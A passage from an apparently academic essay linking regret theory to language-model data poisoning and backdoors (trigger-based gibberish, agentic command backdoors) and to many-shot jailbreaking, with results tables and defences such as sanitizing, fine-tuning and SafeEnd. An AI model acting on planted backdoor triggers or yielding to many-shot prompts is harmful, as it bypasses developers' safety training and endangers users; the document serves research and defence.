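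If the adversary can produce correctly labelled examples of every small size in the direction he needs, a few are enough, and their number grows only with the logarithm of the precision he wants. Correctly labelled spam misled SpamBayes in a similar way, although SpamBayes used a different algorithm.

In experiments on four datasets, the best filter limited how far an example could lie from its class centre along the line joining the two centres. Errors were usually lowest when a filter kept 70% or 90% of the examples. A stricter filter slowed learning, and a looser one let in too many poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues computed the centres from clean data the attacker could not alter, so their results don't rule out the danger of estimating centres from poisoned data.

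### A nearly constant number of documents

Modern language models learn mainly through pretraining, in which they predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in enormous collections of web text. Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker's text may end up in the collection. Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion.

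In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a behaviour that is easy to measure before a model can follow instructions.

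Souly and colleagues measured the perplexity of the text that each model produced on 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token, and it is very high for random text. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. These 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

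The number of poisoned examples needed also changed little with dataset size in fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller set of examples. In one experiment, the attack taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. It succeeded more than 80% of the time once there were 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to similar runs on a Llama model implies that an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. They warn that other formulas might fit the same runs equally well.

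They also note that the backdoors were simple and that more complicated behaviour may need more data. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In a simplified test of alignment training, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a similar procedure almost removed one from a smaller model. They didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the full process that turns a model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading ones.

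### Replications and complications in 2026

*SilentCall* (2026) confirmed that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but found a much higher threshold. The study covered 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, using a backdoor designed to make the model misuse its software tools. The backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it worked often only from about 1,000. Near the threshold, success depended on the random seed.

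Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive later training on clean data. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining set, then trained the models on only clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. With a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests, their largest model (4 billion parameters) issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. The rate was 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

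With a rare trigger, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%. This attack used about 100 million poisoned tokens, more than 200 times the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The threshold of 250 documents therefore seems to apply to one simple behaviour rather than to backdoors in general. But Hu and colleagues show that clean training after pretraining doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. On ordinary tasks, the poisoned and unpoisoned models performed about equally well.

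Clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German when a certain name appeared. These examples had no effect on their own. After the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same task, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared, and never otherwise. With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were.

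The explanation Clarke and colleagues suggest is that when every example contains both the task and the trigger, the data do not show which of them goes with the new behaviour, and the model tends to associate it with the task. Adding clean examples of the task without the trigger corrects this. A minimum number of poisoned examples is still necessary. Someone who tests suspicious data on its own may wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

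### Why average performance hides the damage

A small amount of poison can have almost no effect on average performance. In the restaurant example without a filter, cutting the fake reviews from 25 to 2.5 per 100 honest ones lowers the loss on honest reviews from 0.04 to about 0.0006. The estimate shifts roughly in proportion to the share of fakes, and the loss grows with the square of that shift.

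Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that this quadratic pattern holds whenever the losses are smooth and training ends at a well-defined minimum. In their pretraining runs with random corruption, perplexity on clean data instead rose as a fractional power of the poisoned share. They attribute this to rare examples that carry a lot of information, but for real language models they offer this explanation only as a hypothesis.

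*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) found the same quadratic pattern for a backdoor in a small, exactly solvable model. Clean accuracy changes only in proportion to $\pi^2$, where $\pi$ is the poisoned share. An attacker who cuts the poisoned share to a hundredth needs a trigger ten times as strong if the model's features are fixed, but only about 3.2 times as strong if the model learns its own features.

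Seddik and Seddik call this consistent with the near-constant number of documents, but it only partly explains that number. In their model, a trigger of fixed strength still requires a fixed share of the data to be poisoned. If the clean data grew twentyfold and the number of poisoned examples stayed the same, the trigger would have to be about twice as strong.

### Rare harms inside a regret bound

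None of these papers compares backdoors with Hedge's regret bound. With 10 experts and a million examples, the bound $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$ allows a total regret of about 3,035, and the sharper version allows about 1,073. Being completely wrong on 250 examples adds at most 250 to a learner's total loss, so the learner could fail on every example with a trigger and still satisfy the regret bound. Calibration has the same weakness, since 250 examples in a million can change the calibration error $K_T$ by at most 0.00025.

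A tighter regret bound would not solve the problem, because the attacker chose the labels on the 250 poisoned examples. The Bayesian's log-loss bound of 2.3 for 10 experts is too small to allow bad mistakes on all of them, and a learner can avoid those mistakes only by learning the backdoor.

Suppose a Bayesian spam filter considers two experts. One judges messages normally, and the other makes the same predictions except that it rates any message containing a certain code word as probably legitimate. An attacker adds spam containing the code word to the training data under the label "legitimate". For each of these messages, the normal expert gives that label a probability of 0.1 and the backdoored expert gives it 0.9, so each message multiplies the backdoored expert's odds by 9. Even if its prior probability was one in a billion, 12 such messages raise it above 99%.

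The amount of clean mail makes no difference, because the two experts agree on every message without the code word. This toy case shows how the number of poisoned examples can matter rather than their share. Real models are more complicated, and the experiments needed anywhere from dozens of examples to thousands or more.

The Bayesian's regret is tiny throughout. If the backdoored expert is the best one on the poisoned stream, low regret means doing almost as well as that expert. The harm begins when the spammer sends 10,000 new messages with the code word to people's inboxes. If nobody labels these messages and the filter has stopped learning, the regret calculation never includes them. Twelve correctly labelled messages with the code word would have undone the attack.

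Hedge with a low learning rate would be harder to poison. For two experts and a million messages, the rate would be about 0.00083, and it would take about 25,000 poisoned examples to raise a backdoored expert from one billionth of the weight to half. Souly and colleagues similarly found that lower learning rates required more poisoned examples. But the same learner would also need about 25,000 examples to learn a genuine rare pattern if the expert that predicts it started with the same tiny weight.

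### Guarantees for clean data and corrupted rewards

Low regret does give some protection against general damage. Suppose a stream contains $T$ clean examples and $C$ poisoned ones, and no loss exceeds 1. The learner can do better than the best expert by at most 1 on each poisoned example. Removing those examples from the calculation therefore gives

$$\text{regret on clean examples}\ \le\ \text{Regret}(T+C)+C.$$

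With 10 experts, a million clean examples and 250 poisoned ones, Hedge's regret on the clean examples is at most about 3,285, or 0.0033 per example. Capping the share of poisoned data limits the damage in the same way, since 10% poisoned data adds at most 0.1 to the regret per clean example.

This guarantee would help even in the hard task of Wang and colleagues. If Hedge had one expert for every way of assigning positive or negative signs to the 10,000 features, the bound would limit it to errors on about 27% of the first million clean examples. Gradient descent can be wrong on half of them or more. However, this version of Hedge would need $2^{10{,}000}$ experts, far too many for any computer.

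Similar reasoning applies when a learner sees only the reward of the option it chose and an attacker falsifies some of these rewards. Suppose option A always gives a reward of 0.9 and option B always gives 0.5. A learner tries each option once, then sticks with the one that gave the higher reward. If the attacker changes A's first reward to 0, the learner chooses B forever and earns about 4,000 less over 10,000 rounds than if it had always chosen A.

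Exp3, the version of Hedge for this kind of feedback, keeps trying both options. Its standard regret bound for two options over 10,000 rounds is about 167. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each falsified reward can add at most 2 to its true regret. The attacker must decide what to falsify before he sees which option the learner picks, as in the other guarantees for randomized learners.

These bounds still don't protect against backdoors. The clean data contain no triggers, so a backdoored model can have an excellent record on them.

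### Guarantees for inputs with the trigger

A regret bound could instead cover only the examples that contain the trigger. For 250 such examples and 10 experts, Hedge's bound allows a regret of at most 48, which leaves much less room for failure than 3,035. But this helps only if the labels are trustworthy. If the attacker supplied them, a stronger guarantee on these examples makes the learner fit the backdoor more closely. Somebody must also list the trigger in advance, as with calibration on subsequences, and a sensible attacker will choose one that is not on the list.

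Voting can protect individual inputs even if nobody knows the trigger. The designer assigns each training example to one of 1,001 parts by a fixed rule that depends only on that example, trains one classifier on each part, and follows the majority vote. Each added example enters only one part, so 250 poisoned examples can change at most 250 votes. If, without poison, at least 751 classifiers would reject a spam message containing the code word, then at least 501, still a majority, reject it after the attack. The argument doesn't depend on how the attacker chose his examples, so it also covers correctly labelled poison and attacks on one specific message.

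This guarantee holds up to a certain number of poisoned examples rather than a certain share, which fits the evidence on backdoors. Its drawback is that each classifier trains on only about a thousandth of the data. Splitting 260 billion tokens this way would leave about 260 million for each model, far too few for a good language model. The guarantee also covers only training data, so an attacker can still put misleading examples in a finished model's prompt.

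## Many-shot prompting of language models

After training, a language model can still learn from its prompt, which is called in-context learning. If the prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with one more English word, the model will usually supply the French. Its parameters don't change, and what it learned is lost once the prompt is gone, but the ability is useful because people can show the model a task instead of describing it.

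After pretraining, developers give chat models safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests and stay polite. In many-shot prompting, an attacker tries to get around this training by filling a long prompt with example exchanges, or "shots", in which an assistant does what the training discouraged, and ending with his own request. He writes all the examples himself and doesn't need access to the training data or the model's parameters. He only needs to know that the model tends to continue patterns.

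Anthropic publicized the attack in April 2024 in *Many-shot jailbreaking*. At the start of 2023, a prompt could hold about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. A year later, some models accepted a million or more. A model would normally still refuse after a handful of examples, but Anthropic found that its Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers more and more often as the number of examples rose to 256, the most it tested.

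In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) measured the effect on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They used another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge whether each answer was appropriate. The examples showed an assistant answering harmful questions in one test and insulting the user in the other.

| Examples in the prompt | Appropriate answers, harmful questions | Appropriate answers, insults |
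|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 98% |
| 4 | 96% | 58% |
| 48 | 56% | 4% |

### From a power law to a Bayesian law

The first formula for the effect was a power law. Cem Anil and colleagues found in the full paper, also called *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, that it held up to hundreds of examples. If $L(n)$ is the model's log loss on the unwanted answer after $n$ examples, then roughly

$$L(n)=C\,n^{-\alpha}+c,$$

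where $C$ sets the starting level, $\alpha$ the speed of decline and $c$ a floor. Suppose $C$ is 4, $\alpha$ is 1/2 and $c$ is zero. The loss is then 4 after one example, 1 after 16 and 0.25 after 256, so the model gives the unwanted answer a probability of 2%, then 37%, then 78%.

Anthropic reported that learning from harmless examples followed the same kind of curve, and that larger models often needed fewer examples before they complied. Extra safety training raised $C$ but did not change $\alpha$. In the example, if $C$ doubled, the attacker would need four times as many examples but would still eventually succeed.

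A power law describes the curve without explaining it. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived a different formula by assuming that the model is a Bayesian who doesn't know which task it is facing and treats each example as evidence. With one task behind the examples and a group of alternatives, the probability of the next example after $n$ of them is

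$$p_n=\frac{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn+1}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn}}.$$

- $\rho^+$ is the prior probability of the task that the examples show, and $\rho^-$ that of the alternatives.
- $P^+$ is the probability that the task gives to one of its own examples, and $P^-$ is the probability that the alternatives give to the same example.
- $K$ measures how much the model learns from each example. Examples differ in length and informativeness, so Arora and colleagues estimate $K$ from the data.

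The formula is the Bayesian mixture of experts again, with tasks as the experts and $K$ as the learning rate, so each example multiplies a task's weight by $P^K$. The prediction $p_n$ is the weighted average of $P^+$ and $P^-$. If $P^+ > P^-$, then $p_n$ tends to $P^+$ as $n$ grows, for any prior with $\rho^+ > 0$.

### What a smaller prior costs the attacker

The odds in favour of the unwanted behaviour after $n$ examples are

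$$\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{Kn}.$$

Suppose safety training leaves the odds of the unwanted behaviour at one to a million, and each example in the prompt doubles them. Since $2^{20}$ is about a million, 20 examples bring the odds to even. If further training cuts the initial odds by another factor of 1,000, the attacker needs only 10 more examples.

| Examples | Probability, starting from one to a million | Probability, starting from one to a billion |
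|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 20 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 52% |
| 40 | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

Training that only lowered the prior odds would have to bring them below one to $10^{77}$ to keep the odds below even after 256 such examples. Reducing what the model learns from each example is much more effective. If each example multiplied the odds by 1.1 instead of 2, the attacker would need 145 examples to raise them from one in a million to even. If the examples left the odds unchanged, no number of them would be enough.

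### Suppressed behaviour in small and large models

Arora and colleagues first tested their formula on small models that they trained from scratch, with 8 million to 114 million parameters. The training text came in equal parts from five artificial random processes, so the correct prior for each was 1/5. In the models that learned from examples, the fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, and longer examples gave a higher $K$, as expected.

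They then suppressed four of the five processes in two ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which they trained the model further on text from the favoured process only. A little fine-tuning changed the prior sharply but hardly affected what the model had learned about each process, so examples in the prompt could still bring back the suppressed ones. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the prior shifted.

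The second method, direct preference optimization, trains the model on pairs of texts to prefer one text in each pair. It changed the model's knowledge more than the first method did. It lowered the probabilities the model gave to typical text from the suppressed processes, but also lowered them for typical text from the favoured process.

Arora and colleagues also tested seven larger instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on reasoning questions, personality questions and harmful requests. The table gives each formula's typical error as a fraction of the average probability. The column for small models gives the error when predicting the last 95% of the curve from the first 5%.

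| Formula | Small models, predicting ahead | Large models, fitting the whole curve |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic curve | 0.081 | 0.160 |

The Bayesian formula predicted best on the small models, but the four formulas were nearly tied on the large ones. Arora and colleagues therefore claim only that the behaviour of language models is compatible with Bayesian inference, not that they have proved the models are Bayesian.

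They also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The tuned version had a lower prior for unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples the posterior still rose until it levelled off. They conclude that this tuning changed the prior and not the model's knowledge of the task. They observed directly that the unsafe behaviour came back, but their conclusion depends on accepting the Bayesian formula, since a power law has no prior to change.

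### Why low regret leads to imitation

None of these papers describes the effect in terms of regret, but the log-loss bound for Bayesian mixtures connects the two. Under this bound, the total log loss of a hypothesis with a prior of one in a million can be at most 13.8 nats (units of log loss with natural logarithms) lower than the mixture's. Suppose the hypothesis is "this assistant does what the examples show" and it predicts every answer in the examples with certainty.

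1. The mixture's total log loss on those answers is then at most 13.8, however many examples there are.
2. Every answer to which it gives a probability of one half or less costs at least 0.69, so this can happen at most 19 times.
3. Over 256 examples, the average loss is at most 0.054 per answer, which corresponds to a probability of about 95%.

The mixture's predictions must therefore come to match the examples. As with poisoned training data, the attacker chooses the sequence so that the hypothesis he wants predicts it best, and here that is the hypothesis safety training was meant to suppress. The guarantee still holds, but it is what makes the model vulnerable, so a tighter bound would only let the attacker succeed with fewer examples.

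The learner doesn't have to be exactly Bayesian for the argument to hold. Any learner whose average log-loss regret against this hypothesis tends to zero will also end up imitating, though perhaps more slowly. Under the power law with $C=4$ and $\alpha=1/2$, the total loss over 256 examples is about 122 nats, more than any mixture with a prior of one in a million on this hypothesis could incur in this case. But the average is 0.48 nats per example and still falling. The near tie between the formulas therefore leaves more uncertainty about how quickly the learner will imitate than about whether it will.

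The assumption that the model treats its own answer as the next item in the attacker's sequence is more doubtful. A rival hypothesis, that the user has pasted in a conversation and the assistant will now answer as it normally does, can predict the examples just as well. The examples then leave the odds between the two hypotheses unchanged, so the model's answer depends only on its prior. Low regret on the examples guarantees imitation only if the model lacks such a rival hypothesis or gives it very little weight.

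Ackerman and Panickssery have some evidence that a model can learn this distinction. In a side experiment, they trained Llama to predict the unwanted answers in the examples and to refuse the final request. Further examples then had much less effect, even though the training had rewarded the model for predicting them well. They dropped the method because they feared the model might also be learning the bad behaviour.

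### Do language models have low regret in decisions?

Pretraining minimizes log loss on text, so language models plausibly have low regret under log loss. That would not guarantee low regret in their decisions, since even a perfect Bayesian with excellent log loss can guess wrong a hundred times in a row.

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 and several other models in the standard repeated game. In each round, the prompt listed the past losses of two actions, and the model chose a probability for each. The instructions did not mention regret or any method for using the history. The losses were random or followed a linear or wave-like trend.

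In most cases regret seemed to grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Park and colleagues tested this by checking whether average regret usually fell from one round to the next, and by fitting a curve of the form $t^\beta$ to total regret, where $\beta$ below 1 indicates a no-regret pattern. In the longest runs, of 500 rounds, they gave GPT-4o only each action's total past loss. The table compares GPT-4o's fitted $\beta$ in these runs with those of two no-regret algorithms, follow-the-regularized-leader and follow-the-perturbed-leader. The first was in effect a form of Hedge, and the second adds random noise to each action's record before picking the best.

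| Losses | GPT-4o | Regularized leader | Perturbed leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Random, Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Straight-line trend | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Wave-like trend | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

With $\beta=0.85$, doubling the number of rounds lowers average regret by only 10%. The straight-line fit for GPT-4o was not statistically significant. In shorter runs with the full history, GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than both algorithms. Models playing repeated games against each other also did well in six standard two-player games and a hundred random games with three or four players.

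GPT-4 did well on the alternating sequence that defeats a learner who always follows the current leader, because it detected the pattern. When Park and colleagues made the alternation noisier and less predictable, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4 Turbo showed clear signs of sublinear regret.

The two models also failed against an adaptive adversary. After the model output its probabilities, the adversary assigned a loss of 10 to the action the model favoured and 0 to the other. A learner that always puts 70% on one action loses 7 per round, while the better fixed action loses at most 5 on average, so regret grows by at least 2 per round. A learner can avoid this growth only by keeping its probabilities close to 50:50.

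Park and colleagues proposed training models on a "regret loss", which is computed from the model's own regret on many sampled loss sequences, gives extra weight to the worst ones, and needs no labels for the correct action. For a model with a single simplified attention layer, they proved that the parameters that minimize this loss implement a regularized-leader algorithm. Small transformers trained this way did about as well as that algorithm on the two kinds of sequence on which GPT-4 had failed, but GPT-4 still had lower regret in the repeated games.

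That method works on numbers rather than language. *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* (Park, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to tasks described in words. The model plays the same task several times, the researchers fine-tune it on the runs with the lowest regret, and the cycle repeats. This improved decisions in three small open models and in GPT-4o mini, including on tasks with a different length or number of actions.

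Another 2025 study, *LLMs are Greedy Agents* by Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, found that models tend to settle too early on an action that has done well and often fail to act on what they know. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning reduced both problems.

In July 2026, Park and Ozdaglar added a version for swap regret in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*. They proved that one stationary point of the training, where the gradient is zero, reproduces Blum and Mansour's algorithm, but this doesn't guarantee that training will reach that point. They also call regret minimization unsolved for current language models, a strong claim given that the studies they cite for it date from 2024 and 2025.

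Better decisions of this kind would not alone stop many-shot prompting. Low regret would limit the number of harmful answers if the loss were the harm done and the comparator were "always refuse harmful requests". But a regret-minimizing learner needs information about the losses from its actions, and the attacker's prompt contains no information about harm.

### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to cap the length of prompts, which limits $n$. Anthropic rejected this because users would lose the benefits of long inputs. Fine-tuning the model to refuse prompts that looked like the attack only delayed the harmful answers, as one would expect of a change to the prior. Anthropic had more success classifying and modifying prompts before they reached the model, which in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. This removes the evidence without changing the learner.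 It works as long as the classifier recognizes the attack, and Anthropic was still examining how it affected the models' usefulness.

A more thorough approach would remove the unwanted hypothesis from the comparator class by giving it a prior of zero. If the hypothesis is "continue as in the examples", removing it would also end translation by example and every other useful case of in-context learning. To remove only the harmful versions, a developer would first have to list them. In the experiments on small models, preference optimization came closest to removing knowledge, but it also damaged the favoured process.

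The other route is to stop treating text from the user as evidence about how the assistant should behave. In a chat model's input, special markers show who wrote each part. Input sanitizing removes these markers from the user's text, so an attacker can only imitate the form of a conversation. Ackerman and Panickssery combined this with fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks followed by a proper answer, and others were ordinary conversations and number puzzles meant to preserve the model's normal abilities. The table gives the share of answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate under the longest attacks, most of which contained 48 examples.

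| Test | No defence | Sanitizing | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Fine-tuning also stopped further examples from making the unwanted answer more likely on three of the four sets. On the first set, more examples still made it more likely, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start working again at around 256 examples, about four times as many as fit in the model's prompt.

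This contradicts the finding by Anil and colleagues that such measures changed the starting level but not the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to the imitation conversations they included in the fine-tuning data. They also suspect that their results overstate the benefit of sanitizing, because a small model has trouble recognizing unfamiliar markers. They tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters and an 8,192-token context window, so their results are weak evidence about models that can read hundreds of times as much.

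The measured drawbacks of fine-tuning were small. The fine-tuned model learned to label digits as odd or even from up to 64 examples as well as the original did, and its score on a standard conversation test went from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. It also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. But in long, friendly conversations, two judge models rated the original's replies better in 52% to 59% of cases and the fine-tuned model's better in 18% to 23%.

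*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes SafeEnd, a defence that adds one fixed example of safe behaviour at the end of the prompt. It substantially reduced the success of many-shot jailbreaks on both open and commercial models, with little loss of usefulness. The paper explains the attack as a kind of temporary fine-tuning, in which the examples push the model's internal representation of the request away from the region associated with refusal.

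On the Bayesian account, one refusal can outweigh dozens of examples of compliance, because a hypothesis on which the assistant always complies gives a refusal a very low probability. Suppose 30 examples have raised the odds to about 1,000 to one in favour of that hypothesis, which gives a refusal a probability of one in 10,000, while the alternative makes it nearly certain. A single refusal then brings the odds down to about one to ten. The attacker could make up for it with about 13 more examples, so on this account SafeEnd, like a lower prior, increases the number of examples needed by a fixed amount.

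Instructions in the prompt have a related weakness, because other text can outweigh them too. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) compares a protective system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, with defences that adjust the model's internal activations at every token. As the researchers padded the attacks to make them longer, the system prompt protected the model less, until the model did worse than it did without one. The defences that adjusted activations remained effective against the longer attacks.

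These attacks used a single padded message rather than many-shot prompting. Ackerman and Panickssery had less success with a similar idea against many-shot prompting, because their adjustments to the activations were either too weak to stop it or strong enough to also disrupt ordinary learning from examples.

A model that refused to learn any behaviour from user text would be less useful in a way that the test with odd and even digits doesn't measure, since that test only checks whether the model can still learn a task. A company that pastes in fifty of its past replies to customers wants the model to learn a manner, such as being brief or never apologizing, and those replies are evidence about how the assistant should behave. The model should follow them but ignore fifty examples of insults, although both arrive in the same form and from the same kind of user. To tell them apart, it has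 to judge what the examples teach, which low log loss doesn't require.
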